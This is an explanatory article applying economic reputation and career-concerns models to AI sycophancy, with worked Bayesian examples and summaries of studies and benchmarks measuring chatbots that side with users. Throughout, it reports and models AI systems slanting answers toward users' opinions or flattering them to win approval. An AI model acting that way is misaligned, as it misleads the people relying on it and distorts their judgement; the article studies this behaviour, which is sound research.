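# Career concerns and sycophantic AI: what reputation models predict when evaluators keep revising their trust

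## What are career concerns, and when is an answer sycophantic?

Career concerns are people's incentives to perform well, or at least to look good, because others will judge their future worth by their current performance. Economists developed the theory for managers and employees. A few researchers, mostly in 2026, have applied it to AI systems, whose future use also depends on what people conclude from earlier answers. They hope to explain sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to tell people what they already believe or would like to hear.

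In *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, Klem and Peters (2026) tested how ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek judge the same quarrel when each side describes it. They took 1,000 quarrels from a Reddit forum where people ask strangers to judge them, paired each with a version told from the other side, and allowed only two replies: at fault or not at fault. In one example, a 15-year-old is angry that their mother left for drinks at a sports bar without making dinner, while the mother describes a much-needed night out with coworkers. Each is told that they did nothing wrong. DeepSeek found neither side at fault in 43% of the pairs when tested through its consumer interface, and in 82.3% through the programming interface that developers use. For ChatGPT, the rate was 24 percentage points higher in the consumer version.

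Clearing both people in a quarrel does not always prove sycophancy, because sometimes neither behaved badly, and the format doesn't allow for that possibility. But the quarrels were the same on both routes, so the 39-point difference must come from the systems.

The same pattern appears in ordinary economic decisions. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, had 1,500 people work through tasks such as splitting $1,000 between a savings account and a stock fund. Participants first stated their leaning, and some then talked to a chatbot. The chatbot was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument if it supported the participant's leaning. Because people steer their own conversations, the researchers also examined the chatbot's first reply to 60 standard opening messages, which expressed two opposite leanings for each of 30 tasks, and still found a gap of 23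 points.

### Where the theory comes from

Employers usually cannot see how hard a manager works, only the results, which also depend on ability and luck. Economists call the resulting temptation to slack off moral hazard, and the usual remedy is a contract that ties pay to results. In 1980 Eugene Fama argued that firms can often do without such a contract because the labour market disciplines managers by itself. A manager who slacks off looks less able, so other employers offer less the next year.

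Fama did not explicitly model the hidden effort. Bengt Holmström did so in a 1982 paper, which was published in a journal in 1999 as *Managerial Incentive Problems*. The journal version is almost unchanged apart from technical corrections, some newer references and an added abstract.

Holmström found that Fama was right under narrow assumptions and wrong in general. Reputation does make managers work, but mainly while employers are still unsure how good they are. It can also do damage, for example when a manager's job is to find investments and propose them to the firm. Each investment also tests the manager's talent. On average the test leaves the manager's reputation unchanged, but it makes future pay uncertain. A manager who dislikes risk will therefore prefer to report finding nothing worth investing in, and nobody can show otherwise. Whether career motives help or harm depends on how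 closely what builds the manager's reputation matches what earns the firm money.

For an AI system, the employer's role is played by an evaluator, such as a user deciding whether to come back, a paid rater scoring answers, or a company choosing between model versions. The system's standing is the evaluator's current belief about how good or honest it is, and its future use depends on that belief. The analogy requires the same two conditions as Holmström's model of managers. There must be a later period in which the system benefits from its standing, and the evaluator must be uncertain about the system's quality, since otherwise she would learn nothing about it from a good answer today.

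### How an evaluator revises trust

Suppose an evaluator thinks a new chatbot is equally likely to be strong or weak on tax questions. A strong one gets 90% of them right and a weak one 60%. She checks one answer, and it is right. Out of 100 strong and 100 weak chatbots, 90 strong ones and 60 weak ones would have given a right answer, so the chance that she has a strong one is 90 in 150, or 60%. Had the answer been wrong, the chance would have been 10 in 50, or 20%, because 10 strong ones and 40 weak ones would have given a wrong answer. This calculation applies Bayes' rule. The 50% she started with is her prior, and the 60% or 20% she ends with is her posterior.

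One mistake lowers this chatbot's standing by 30 points, and one success raises it by only 10. But she expects a right answer 75% of the time, so her expected estimate after the answer is 0.75 × 60% + 0.25 × 20% = 50%, where she began. Holmström's cautious manager avoided the test because it carried the same kind of risk, with no expected gain in standing.

The calculation assumes that she can check the answer. Often she can't, and then she has little to compare it with except her own opinion, so she may start to treat agreement with that opinion as evidence that the answer is good.

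The more the evaluator already knows, the less she should revise her estimate after one observation. Economists measure how certain a belief is by its precision, which is one divided by its variance. Say she rates the chatbot's quality at 70 out of 100, with a standard deviation of 10. The variance is 100 and the precision is 0.01. A test with a standard deviation of 20 has a variance of 400 and a precision of 0.0025. If the errors follow a bell curve, the weight on the new result is its share of the total precision, here 0.0025 / 0.0125, or one fifth. A score of 80 therefore raises her estimate from 70 to 72. After twenty such tests, her precision has grown to 0.06, and a result ten points above her estimate raises it by only 0.4, so a system with a long record has less to gain from looking good on one more test.

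Career concerns also depend on how much an agent values the future. A discount factor is the weight, from 0 to 1, that an agent gives to the next period's payoff relative to today's. With a factor of 0.9, a gain of 100 counts as 90 if it comes one period later and 81 if it comes two periods later. With a factor of 0, the agent cares only about today's payoff and has no career concerns. For a manager, a period might be a year. For a chatbot, it could be one message, one month of a subscription or one version of the model, and it is not obvious which a given theory should use.

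### Signalling, signal jamming and cheap talk

Economists model someone who wants to look good in several ways. In a signalling model, the agent knows its own quality and does something visible to show it. The textbook case is a student who works for good grades in a subject they will never use, because employers read the grades as a sign of ability. An AI system would fit this model only if it had information about its own reliability that the evaluator lacked.

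Holmström's manager may be as unsure of his talent as everyone else. Employers can't see his effort, which makes his results look better than his talent alone would. They know that anyone in his position would do this, so they subtract the effort they expect. This keeps them from being fooled, but he can't stop, because they would subtract it anyway and underestimate his talent. Drew Fudenberg and Jean Tirole called this kind of model signal jamming. A chatbot's version would be a bias towards pleasing answers. Users would expect the bias and allow for it, so they would underrate any single system that dropped it.

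In cheap talk models, by contrast, such as Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel's from 1982, the agent only sends a message, which takes no effort and which the listener cannot verify. The listener can learn more from the message when the two sides' interests are closer. Chatbot answers look much like cheap talk, since an agreeable sentence takes no more effort to produce than a disagreeable one, although users can sometimes check what they are told.

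Real cases mix these features. Cheng and Reshidi (2026), in *AI Sycophancy from Surprise-Based Verification*, build on Holmström but assume the company knows how precise its model is. They depart from cheap talk by having the company commit in advance to a rule for turning the model's assessments into answers. In their theory, the company is the one that cares about its reputation, which seems sensible because the theory then doesn't require the model to want anything.

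### Substance and tone

Cheng and Reshidi also give the clearest definition of sycophancy. An answer is sycophantic if it is closer to the user's prior opinion than the model's best estimate is, and exaggerated if it is farther away. Suppose a user expects to lose 2 kilos on a diet, and the model's best estimate is 6. An answer of 4 is sycophantic, 8 is an exaggeration, and 6 is honest. The slant is the distance between the best estimate and a more welcome answer, here 2 kilos.

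Sycophancy is judged against the model's own estimate, not the truth, so an honest answer can be wrong. A model can also change its answer without being sycophantic if the user has supplied a new fact. *Pander Score* (2026) accounts for this by counting only support for a claim that follows the user's apparent stance beyond any new evidence the user gave. A sycophantic answer does not have to contain an error. *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (2026) explicitly drops that requirement, and Conlon and Schwardmann's chatbot shows why, since a one-sided choice of arguments can slant advice even if every argument is sound.

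Sycophancy of tone is everyday flattery, such as praise, reassurance and softened criticism. It often comes with slanted substance, and ELEPHANT, the best-known benchmark for advice, covers both. Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2025) introduced it in *Social Sycophancy*, which defines the behaviour as excessive protection of the user's "face", the self-image a person tries to keep up in company. The benchmark, from which Klem and Peters later took their quarrels, originally covered five behaviours. Emotional validation and indirect language concern wording, while endorsing the user's conduct, suggesting only coping measures and accepting the user's framing concern content. On open-ended questions, the eight models tested offered emotional validation in 76% of replies, against 22% for human advisers, and accepted the user's framing in 90%, against 60%. One person had left bags of rubbish hanging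 on a tree because the park had no bins. GPT-4o called the intention to clean up "commendable", while the Reddit verdict was that the person was at fault.

*FIGS* (2026), a rival benchmark, objects that ELEPHANT counts warmth as a fault. In one of its experiments, replies written to score as low as possible on three ELEPHANT measures passed, but most did so by being cold and then failed a separate check for well-judged validation.

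Specialists also disagree about which behaviours are sycophantic. Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) surveyed 106 experts for *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?*, and 94.3% agreed that sycophancy is a significant problem in current systems. The same experts rated 24 behaviours from −3 (highly non-sycophantic) to +3 (highly sycophantic). The reliability of a single expert's ratings was 0.184, on a scale where 1 would mean that all experts gave the same ratings. The average over all 106 had a reliability of 0.960, but averaging over that many people produces a figure this high even when individual experts agree as little as these did.

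The disagreement follows a pattern. Experts recognised sycophancy towards a user's position both when it was open (an average rating of 1.13) and when it worked through framing and omission (1.20). They also recognised open sycophancy towards the user as a person, such as unwarranted praise, but gave subtler forms, such as a deferential manner, an average of only 0.14.

Benchmarks also define sycophancy differently. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) uses three of them. One counts how often a model abandons a correct answer after a rebuttal, another counts how often it mirrors a user's opinion, and the third, ELEPHANT, counts face-saving. Ye and colleagues point out that Google's Gemini ranked as the most sycophantic model on the rebuttal benchmark and the least sycophantic on ELEPHANT. Both rankings can be correct if the tests measure different things, but calling one model "more sycophantic"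 than another is close to meaningless without specifying the kind of sycophancy.

Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Claims About Language Models*, point out that "sycophancy" implies a motive and someone whose favour the sycophant seeks. Yet none of the five ways of measuring sycophancy that they identified included how people perceive the answers. If a model changes its answer when asked "Are you sure?", for example, it may only be unstable. The researchers prefer to call such results "agreeableness bias" unless a study has also measured human perception. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) has since provided a validated questionnaire for doing so.

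The objection about motive has some merit, but career-concerns theory offers a partial answer that doesn't require looking inside the model. If an answer is slanted for the sake of reputation, the slant should shrink when nothing in the future depends on the evaluator's opinion. Researchers can test this prediction by observing behaviour. Testing is easier for substance than for tone, because slant in substance can be measured against a best estimate, and nobody has a comparable baseline for the right amount of warmth.

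### Training on human feedback

Chatbots acquire much of their manner in a late stage of training called reinforcement learning from human feedback. In the standard version, the model produces two or more answers to a question and a person picks the best. Developers use many such choices to train a second model, the reward model, to predict how much people would like an answer. They then adjust the chatbot over many rounds so that its answers score higher. Some companies also use feedback from ordinary users, such as thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. All these signals record approval, which is an imperfect stand-in for accuracy. If raters tend to prefer answers that agree with them, the reward model will learn to score agreement highly and the chatbot will learn to agree. In the survey by Ye and colleagues, 88.7% of the experts agreed that this kind of training is the main cause of sycophancy.

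Sycophancy is a career concern only if today's answer changes an evaluator's opinion of the system and that opinion determines how much people use it later. A high score from a reward model would not be enough by itself, because it rewards only the answer just given, much as a piece rate pays for one shirt.

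## What does Holmström's model predict about flattery?

In Holmström's model, the size of the agent's incentive to look good depends on how unsure the evaluator is, how noisy her evidence is and how much the agent values the future. Holmström's 1999 paper is about managers' effort, not flattery or AI. But the algebra applies to any hidden action that makes results look better, and slanting an answer towards the evaluator's opinion may be one. The predictions below come from replacing effort with slant in the model, and Holmström did not claim them himself.

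This substitution has a precedent in the career-concerns model in *Incentives in Markets, Firms and Governments* (Acemoglu, Kremer and Mian, 2004), where strong incentives lead people to put effort into signalling that produces nothing.

### The set-up

Each time the evaluator asks a question, she sees how good the answer looks, which the model represents by a number, y:

y = η + a + ε

Here η (eta) is the AI's quality, a is the slant, and ε (epsilon) is noise, such as an unusually easy question or the evaluator's mood. The evaluator sees only the total of the three. Neither she nor the AI knows η, but they share an estimate of it, m, with precision h. The noise is zero on average and has precision h_ε. Both η and ε follow bell curves.

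The evaluator relies on the AI more when her estimate of its quality is higher. Here "the AI" means whoever sets the slant, which may be the company. In each period its payoff is the evaluator's estimate minus a penalty for slanting, g(a), and the discount factor β reduces the weight of later periods. The penalty rises at an increasing rate as slant grows. For a manager, the penalty exists because effort is tiring, but agreeing is no extra work for an AI, so the penalty must come from elsewhere, perhaps from errors that users discover later or from a part of training that rewards accuracy.

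Holmström's employers pay for expected effort as well as ability, because effort produces output. An evaluator gets nothing from slant, so her reliance depends only on quality. This difference doesn't affect the incentive, because expected effort enters the wage as a fixed amount that the manager cannot change.

### One answer

Liang (2022) works through the shortest version of the model for students in *Information and Learning in Economic Theory*. In this application, the AI gives one answer, and the evaluator then decides how much to rely on the AI in future.

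Suppose she puts the AI's quality at 5, with a precision of 1, and the noise also has a precision of 1. She can't see the slant, but she can put herself in the AI's position and work out how much to expect. Call that amount a*. If a* is 0.45 and the answer looks like a 6.45, she subtracts the 0.45 and treats the answer as evidence of a quality of 6. Her prior and the new evidence are equally precise, so she moves halfway, to 5.5. In general:

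new estimate = m + w(y − a* − m), where w = h_ε/(h + h_ε)

The AI shares her prior, so it expects its answer to look like m + a on average. Its expected standing after the answer is therefore m + w(a − a*). Each further unit of slant adds w to that, and it is worth adding as long as the discounted gain exceeds the cost of the last unit. The AI stops where

βw = g'(a)

If β = 0.9 and g(a) = a²/2, the cost of the last unit of slant is a, so the slant is 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45, exactly what the evaluator expected. Economists call this an equilibrium because neither side has a reason to change what it does.

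With the same numbers, an honest answer from an AI of quality 5 would look like a 5 on average. The evaluator would subtract the 0.45 of slant she expects and lower her estimate to about 4.78. The AI would gain 0.10 by not slanting but lose 0.20 in discounted standing. Holmström compares the manager's position to a rat race. If the AI could prove that it had given up slanting, it would gain the 0.10 without losing any standing.

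### Many answers

In a longer relationship, one flattering answer keeps paying. In the example, one unit of slant raises the evaluator's estimate by 1/2 after the first answer. After the second, the first answer makes up only a third of what she knows, so the same unit is still worth 1/3, and after the third it is worth 1/4. Discounting these gains at 0.9 gives

0.9 × 1/2 + 0.81 × 1/3 + 0.729 × 1/4 + … ≈ 1.56

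With g(a) = a²/2, the slant in the first answer equals that sum, which is more than three times the slant in the one-answer version.

For the general case, write h_t for the evaluator's precision just before answer t. Each answer adds h_ε to it, so after k more answers it is h_(t+k) = h_t + k·h_ε. The condition for the best slant is then

β·h_ε/h_(t+1) + β²·h_ε/h_(t+2) + β³·h_ε/h_(t+3) + … = g'(a)

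or, more compactly, the sum over k from 1 of β^k·h_ε/h_(t+k) equals g'(a).

The formula in Holmström's paper is slightly different. Heinsalu (2018), in *Corrigendum to "Managerial Incentive Problems"*, found that the published sum starts one term too early, with h_ε/h_t at full weight. The extra term rewards today's effort with today's wage, although employers set that wage before they see today's output. In the example, the mistake would raise the slant from 1.56 to 2.56. Heinsalu found that Holmström's results remain qualitatively the same after the errors are corrected.

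The slant falls as the evaluator learns. With h_ε = 1 and β = 0.9:

| Evaluator's precision | Answers seen so far | Slant in the next answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0 | 1.56 |
| 2 | 1 | 1.23 |
| 5 | 4 | 0.80 |
| 10 | 9 | 0.53 |
| 20 | 19 | 0.32 |
| 100 | 99 | 0.08 |

If β is 0, every term in the sum is 0 and so is the slant, whatever the evaluator's precision.

Whether the slant approaches zero depends on the cost function, which Holmström assumed only to be increasing and convex. Heinsalu points out that if the first few units of effort have zero marginal cost, effort settles at the end of that range rather than at zero. This matters more for chatbots than for managers, because a chatbot may lose nothing by going along with a user on a harmless point. Some slant would then remain even if the evaluator knew the AI perfectly.

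### When quality keeps changing

If ability is fixed, the incentive to build a reputation does not last. Holmström made it last by letting ability drift, adding a random shock with precision h_δ in each period. An evaluator's knowledge of a chatbot also goes out of date, because companies update their models.

Her precision now stops growing at the point where each answer teaches her just as much as the drift makes her forget. Let μ (mu) be the weight she then gives to her old estimate, which leaves 1 − μ for the latest answer. One unit of slant raises her next estimate by 1 − μ, the one after that by μ(1 − μ), then by μ²(1 − μ), and so on. Adding up the discounted gains gives

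β(1 − μ)/(1 − βμ) = g'(a)

The weight μ depends only on the ratio r = h_ε/h_δ, through μ = 1 + r/2 − √(r + r²/4). If r is 0.5, then μ is 0.5, and with β = 0.9 the slant settles at 0.45/0.55, or about 0.82. (Heinsalu corrected Holmström's general formula for this case too, because it contains one factor of μ too many. Taken literally it would give 0.41. The steady-state formula that Holmström printed is right, although it doesn't follow from the general one.)

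Drift prevents the incentive from disappearing, but it also weakens it. In this steady state, the evaluator's precision before each answer is exactly 1, as in the first row of the table, but the slant is 0.82 instead of 1.56 because the effect of a good impression fades faster, as 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 instead of 1/2, 1/3, 1/4. In its first four answers, an AI of fixed quality therefore flatters more than one whose quality drifts, and from the fifth onwards it flatters less.

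The slant moves steadily towards its long-run level, from above or below depending on how precise the evaluator's initial belief is. It falls from 1.22 to 0.82 if her initial precision is 0.25, and rises from 0.17 to 0.82 if it is 10. By this reasoning, a company that started updating a chatbot its users already knew well would gradually make it more flattering.

Actual updates come in jumps rather than as a steady drift. If the argument extends to these jumps, slant should be highest just after a release, when evaluators know least about the new version, and should fall before the next release, when a good impression has little time left to be useful. This pattern is an extrapolation, but researchers could look for it by comparing a version's answers over its lifetime.

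In Holmström's paper, drift is good for managers' effort. As β approaches 1, the left side of the steady-state formula also approaches 1, where managers work exactly as hard as they should. In this case, Fama was right that the labour market can replace contracts. If we replace effort with slant, however, the right amount is zero, and the same conditions produce the most lasting flattery.

### Five predictions

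The numbers in these examples depend on values chosen for convenience, so only the direction of each effect is worth testing. A test needs a measure of slant, such as how far an answer moves when the AI learns the evaluator's opinion. The model then predicts the following.

1. Slant occurs even though nobody is fooled. Evaluators who have learned to expect flattery should still get it, while their estimates of the AI's quality are right on average.
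2. Slant falls as evaluators become certain. In the example it drops from 1.56 to 0.53 as precision rises from 1 to 10. An AI with a long, well-known record should flatter less than a new one.
3. Slant persists if quality keeps changing. It should fade for a model that never changes and level off for one that does.
4. Slant rises with patience. With an evaluator whose precision is 1, it is 0 when β is 0, 0.39 when β is 0.5, 1.56 when β is 0.9 and 3.65 when β is 0.99.
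5. Slant falls when ratings are noisier. Doubling the standard deviation of the noise cuts the first answer's slant from 1.56 to 0.90, and the long-run slant under drift from 0.82 to 0.73.

There is a little evidence that people put in less effort as their reputation becomes established. Holmström cites a 1981 study by Medoff and Abraham in which younger workers were more productive than older ones in the same kind of job, but calls the evidence less than overwhelming. The study is weak evidence here because age differs from reputation in too many ways.

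The prediction about patience is probably the cleanest test, because a habit of agreeing picked up in training would not weaken with an evaluator who will never return. The first prediction, that flattery persists even when evaluators see through it, is much weaker evidence, because such a habit would persist too.

The model's least intuitive prediction is that noisier ratings reduce flattery. Holmström's evaluator never sees the slant, however clear the ratings are, so noise does not hide it any further. Noise only makes her give each answer less weight. The effect of noise also fades with experience. After 20 answers, the slant is 0.31 with the clearer ratings and 0.28 with the noisier ones.

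The effect of better information on flattery depends on what the information is about. Dewatripont, Jewitt and Tirole (1999) proved in *The Economics of Career Concerns, Part I* that separate information about an agent's talent weakens the career-concerns incentive, whereas information about the noise strengthens it. An exercise in Liang's notes gives a numerical example. In the one-answer version without discounting, with every precision equal to 1, the slant is 1/2. If the evaluator also has an independent test of the AI's quality that is as precise as the answer, the slant falls to 1/3, because she depends less on how the answer looks. If she instead has equally precise information about the noise, such as how hard the question was, the slant rises to 2/3. An experimenter who gave evaluators more information without distinguishing these two kinds could therefore see the slant rise or fall.

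Unlike a noisier rating, a coarser one can strengthen the incentive to impress the evaluator. In an example by Dewatripont and colleagues, a student's talent is 0, 1 or 5 with equal probability, and working hard adds one point to the grade. If employers see the grade, hard work helps only a student of talent 0, who then passes for a 1, so on average it raises their estimate of the student's talent by at most 1/3. If employers see only whether the student got at least 1 point, a student who works always passes and is grouped with the most talented, so hard work raises the estimate by at least 2/3 on average. A thumbs-up button could similarly strengthen the incentive to flatter when an answer is near the borderline. The example relies on an odd distribution of talent, though. When talent and noise both follow bell curves, as they do in Holmström's model, full grades give the stronger incentive.

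### Evaluators who expect no flattery

Few people work out the equilibrium slant before they judge an answer. In this model, a naive evaluator, who takes every answer at face value, receives the same amount of flattery as one who allows for it.

The reason is that the AI's expected standing is m + w(a − a*). The slant that the evaluator expects, a*, shifts this standing up or down, but each extra unit of actual slant still adds w. In Heinsalu's statement of the version with many answers, expected effort again appears only in terms that the agent's choice can't affect. Echenique and Li (2025), in *Implicit Incentive Provision with Misspecified Learning*, find the same separation in a one-period model whose evaluators hold a fixed and wrong belief about the agent's average ability. Their market rewards the agent with a fixed share of the observed outcome, plus terms that don't depend on the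 agent's actual effort.

The evaluator's estimate of the AI's quality depends on whether she corrects for flattery. With the values used in the table, a naive evaluator overrates the AI by 0.78 after one answer and by 0.96 after three, which is almost one standard deviation of her initial uncertainty. The error then shrinks to 0.81 after nine answers and 0.24 after a hundred, because the AI slants less as she becomes more certain and the early flattery makes up a smaller share of what she has seen. If quality drifts, the error instead builds up to 0.82, the full amount of the long-run slant, and stays there. An evaluator who subtracts the right amount makes no such error on average at any stage.

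If this is correct, warning users about flattery would improve their judgement of chatbots without making the chatbots less flattering. Researchers also couldn't tell from the slant alone whether evaluators see through it, so they would have to measure what evaluators believe.

The result depends on the assumption that slant and quality add together. *Robust Contracting with Career Concerns* (2025) explains that effort then doesn't change how much performance reveals about ability. Without that assumption, effort can change it, and employers' expectations then affect the incentive to work. A contract may get people to work when employers expect effort and regard performance as informative, but fail when employers expect shirking. Expectations could plausibly affect the incentive to flatter in the same way. If strong and weak chatbots sound much the same once they flatter, an evaluator who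 expects flattery will learn little from a pleasing answer and revise her estimate less. A naive evaluator would revise it more, and so would attract more slant than an experienced one.

Naive listeners also change the outcome in models of pure communication. Ottaviani and Squintani (2006), in *Naive audience and communication bias*, study an adviser whose interests only partly match those of a listener who may take the message at face value. They describe an equilibrium in which the adviser inflates the message and the resulting action is biased, but more information gets through than if every listener were fully strategic. Among other factors, they work out the effect of the proportion of naive listeners. So the claim that naive evaluators meet the same slant as strategic ones is specific to Holmström's model and doesn't extend to models of advice in general.

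### What the predictions assume

The model makes the standard assumption that the AI knows no more about its own quality than the evaluator does. *Rating Multiple Agents with Career Concerns* (2026), which extends Holmström's model to several agents, adopts it explicitly to rule out signalling. The assumption is doubtful for chatbots, at least if the company sets the slant, because companies test their models extensively before release. A company that knew its model was strong might try to prove it, and a company with a weak model might imitate it.

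The prediction that flattery fades also depends on the assumption that slant adds to quality. In *Career concerns with exponential learning*, effort and ability are complements, so only a skilled agent who exerts effort can achieve the single breakthrough. Effort then has a single peak over a career, which need not come at the start. Holmström gives a simpler case in which output is effort multiplied by ability. Managers with a high reputation then work too hard, and those with a low one work too little. If flattery is more convincing from an AI that people already admire, the most trusted systems could similarly flatter most.

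Another assumption is that a single evaluator sees and remembers every answer. A user who talks to the same chatbot every day comes close to this, but raters who each score a few answers do not, unless somebody combines their scores. The AI must also be risk-neutral, since an agent that disliked uncertainty about its future standing would have other motives, like Holmström's manager who avoids investments.

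The most important assumption, though, is that agreement makes an answer look better. It is easy to overlook because it is built into the equation y = η + a + ε. We can make it explicit with y = η + s·a + ε, where s is how much one unit of slant improves the look of an answer. (Echenique and Li include a similar parameter for the productivity of effort.) The left side of the condition for the best slant is then multiplied by s. With the values used above, the first answer's slant is 1.56 if s is 1, 0.78 if s is 0.5, and 0 if agreement makes no impression. Career concerns alone therefore predict whatever the evaluator takes for a sign of quality, which includes flattery only if agreement makes an answer look better.

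There is direct evidence that s is positive, at least for personal advice. In the experiments in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026; preprint, Cheng, 2025), people rated sycophantic answers as higher in quality, placed more trust in the AI that gave them, and were more willing to use it again. The result may not carry over to factual questions, because people who want to hear that they are in the right may judge answers differently from people who want to know what a tax rule says.

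There is also a theoretical argument that s could be negative for factual estimates. In the model by Cheng and Reshidi, a well-informed AI relies more on its own evidence and less on the common prior, so its answers tend to be farther from what the user expected. A bold answer therefore signals reliability, and concern for reputation alone leads the AI to exaggerate.

Dewatripont and colleagues give an example in which the sign changes. A worker enjoys running a machine up to a certain point, but the employer can observe only the machine's wear, which increases with use. The employer takes wear as a sign of low talent, so the worker runs the machine less, hoping that its good condition will pass for skill. A chatbot that training had inclined toward agreement would be in the same position with an evaluator who counted agreement against it. Suppose its preferred slant, with no reputation at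 stake, were 2, and moving a distance d away from that lowered its payoff by d²/2. If s were −1, career concerns would reduce its slant to 0.44.

The same reasoning applies to accuracy. Suppose a is the care taken over an answer, such as checking a source or redoing a calculation, and the evaluator can tell careful answers from careless ones. The algebra is the same, so the AI puts 1.56 units of care into its first answer to a new evaluator. This case is much closer to what Holmström had in mind, because the extra effort also improves the work.

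An AI can be both careful and agreeable. If care and slant have separate disutility functions of the same form, the model predicts that each will be proportional to how much it makes an answer look better. The evaluator's uncertainty, the discount factor and the noise raise or lower both by the same percentage. Making the AI's future depend less on its standing would then reduce both flattery and care, and the balance between them would change only if evaluators judged answers differently.

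## Does concern for reputation make an adviser agreeable or honest?

The manager in Holmström's model knows nothing that his employers would like to learn, so he has nothing to misreport. An adviser has evidence, and his reputation may depend on what he reports. Some economic models of this case predict reports that lean towards the evaluator's opinion, while others predict exaggeration, or honesty until the gain from lying is large enough. The predictions differ mostly because the models make different assumptions about what the evaluator can compare a report with and what she suspects about the adviser. The models are about employees, newspapers, forecasters and car mechanics, so applying them to chatbots is an argument by analogy.

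### When the evaluator has only her own opinion

A boss who wants an employee to investigate properly has to reward good reports. If nobody will ever find out the right answer, she can judge a report only by what she already thinks. Prendergast (1993) showed in *A Theory of "Yes Men"* that employees then have an incentive to conform to her opinion.

Overcoming Bias' *Why Yes Men* explains the mechanism. A boss has a rough estimate of some number, and her employee can work to get a better one. Because both are estimating the same number, a more accurate report will usually be closer to her estimate, so paying him for closeness gets him to work. But it also gives him a reason to find out what she thinks.

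Suppose she asks how many weeks a job will take. His own investigation points to 20, with an error variance of 4, and her private guess is equally accurate. He then overhears a remark that suggests she is thinking of 10. The remark has an error variance of 8 as a guide to her opinion. Her opinion is also evidence about the job, so he should lower his best estimate to 17.5 weeks. But his best guess of her opinion is 15, and if his pay depends on being close to it, he reports 15, a slant of 2.5 weeks from his best estimate.

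She can't fully undo this, even if she knows exactly what he is doing. His report is the average of his finding and the hint, so she can double it and subtract her own opinion, but the error in the hint remains. The result has an error variance of 12 instead of 4, so it should get a third of the weight that an honest report of his finding would.

If the boss tells her subordinate her opinion outright, he repeats it, and his investigation contributes nothing. A boss in this model should therefore hide her opinion until the last moment, but the objection in Overcoming Bias is that real bosses with yes-men usually make their opinions clear. One explanation offered there is that the boss has her own boss, who judges her by whether her subordinates agree with her. Chatbot users also tend to give their opinions away, often in the wording of the question, but the simpler explanation in their case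 is that they aren't trying to design an incentive.

Prendergast finds that conformity causes inefficiency even if workers don't mind risk, and that it probably makes firms centralise more decisions. A firm may even do better to give up incentive pay in order to keep its workers honest. Conformity becomes a career concern if the boss also uses agreement to decide whom to keep. She has reason to do so if she thinks abler employees come closer to the truth.

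### When agreement is good evidence

Prendergast's boss rewards agreement because she has no better evidence to judge by. In *Media Bias and Reputation* (2006), a paper about newspapers, Matthew Gentzkow and Jesse Shapiro showed that agreeing with readers can raise a source's standing even when those readers reason perfectly and want only accurate news.

Suppose a question has two possible answers, A and B, and everyone starts out believing that A is right with probability 0.8. A source is either always right or right 70% of the time, and the reader thinks the two types are equally likely. A source that is always right names A 80% of the time, because A is right that often. A 70% source names A 62% of the time if it reports what it sees (0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.62).

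If the reader hears A, the chance that the source is perfect therefore rises from 0.5 to 0.8/(0.8 + 0.62), or about 0.56. If she hears B, it falls to 0.2/(0.2 + 0.38), or about 0.34. Her reasoning is correct, because weak sources make more errors and so produce surprising answers more often.

A weak source that cares about its reputation will sometimes name A when its evidence points to B. If it cares about nothing else and nobody ever checks its answers, it will do this until both answers are equally good for its reputation, which happens when it names A 80% of the time, as a strong source does. It then names A in 47% of the cases where its evidence points to B. This does little harm in this example, because a 70% source whose evidence points to B is right only 37% of the time. With a prior of 0.6 instead of 0.8, that evidence would be right 61% of the time, and the source would still suppress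 it in 13% of cases.

In the extended version of Holmström's equation, s stood for how much agreement makes an answer look better. Gentzkow and Shapiro's argument is a reason to expect s to be positive for factual questions too, at least when the evaluator can't check the answer and doesn't think weak sources are already copying her opinion.

### When the evaluator later learns the truth

Checking weakens this motive but doesn't always remove it. The 70% source that sees B still thinks A is right with probability 0.63, so it is more likely to be proved right if it names A.

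In *Reputational cheap talk*, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2006) study an expert who knows that the evaluator will eventually see the truth. He cares only about whether she thinks he is well informed, and at first they assume that he doesn't know his own ability. With two possible answers, A and B, where A is more likely, he can be honest as long as the prior probability of A is no higher than his average accuracy. An expert who is equally likely to be perfect or 70% accurate has an average accuracy of 85%. If the prior for A is 0.8, he reports what he sees. If it is 0.9, B has a probability of only 0.39 even after he sees evidence for it, so he would rather name A. The evaluator knows that he would name A whatever he saw, so she learns nothing from him.

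Ottaviani and Sørensen prove that when the possible answers form a continuous range, honesty is impossible for nearly every combination of a prior belief and a way of valuing reputation. Where honesty does hold, a tiny change in either one is enough to destroy it. Honesty fails because the expert's findings contain information about his ability as well as about the question. Some findings therefore make him look more able than others, and he will want to claim one of those.

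They give two exceptions. In one, the expert's evidence is either exactly right or pure noise, so only the figure he saw has any chance of being exactly right. In the other, nobody has a prior expectation for him to lean towards.

In their main examples, an expert whom the evaluator believes to be honest leans towards what she already expected, because an extreme figure is more likely to look like the product of noise. The user in the earlier example expects to lose 2 kilos on a diet, while the adviser's best estimate is 6. If the prior and the evidence are equally precise, the best estimate is halfway between them, so the adviser's evidence alone must have pointed to 10. A user who expects an honest best estimate will hear 6 and work back to 10. But the adviser thinks the truth is probably near 6 and would look better informed if she believed his evidence had pointed there, so he says 4,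 from which she works back to 6.

This can't last if the user understands it. If she expected the expert to go only half as far from her opinion as he should, she would double the distance, and he would then have a reason to halve it again. This rules out reports on any precise scale, but cruder reports can last. In one equilibrium with bell curves, the expert says only whether his evidence was above or below what she expected.

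If her prior has a standard deviation of 4 kilos, "above" moves her estimate from 2 to about 4.3, whether his own best estimate was 2.5 or 9. Her estimates are right on average, but their average squared error is about 10.9 with "above" or "below", compared with 8 with an honest report and 16 without any advice. The expert gains nothing from this on average either, provided his payoff rises in a straight line with his reputation.

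### Slant that can be subtracted and information that is lost

Holmström's evaluator loses no information, because she can subtract the slant she expects. She can do this because the slant doesn't depend on anything only the agent knows. But in the models of advice, the distortion depends on what the adviser found, and advisers with different findings give the same report.

Morris (2001) makes a similar distinction in *Political Correctness*. Speakers who want to avoid giving a bad impression may only change their wording, and listeners can still work out what they mean. Their caution does harm when it destroys information that listeners can't recover.

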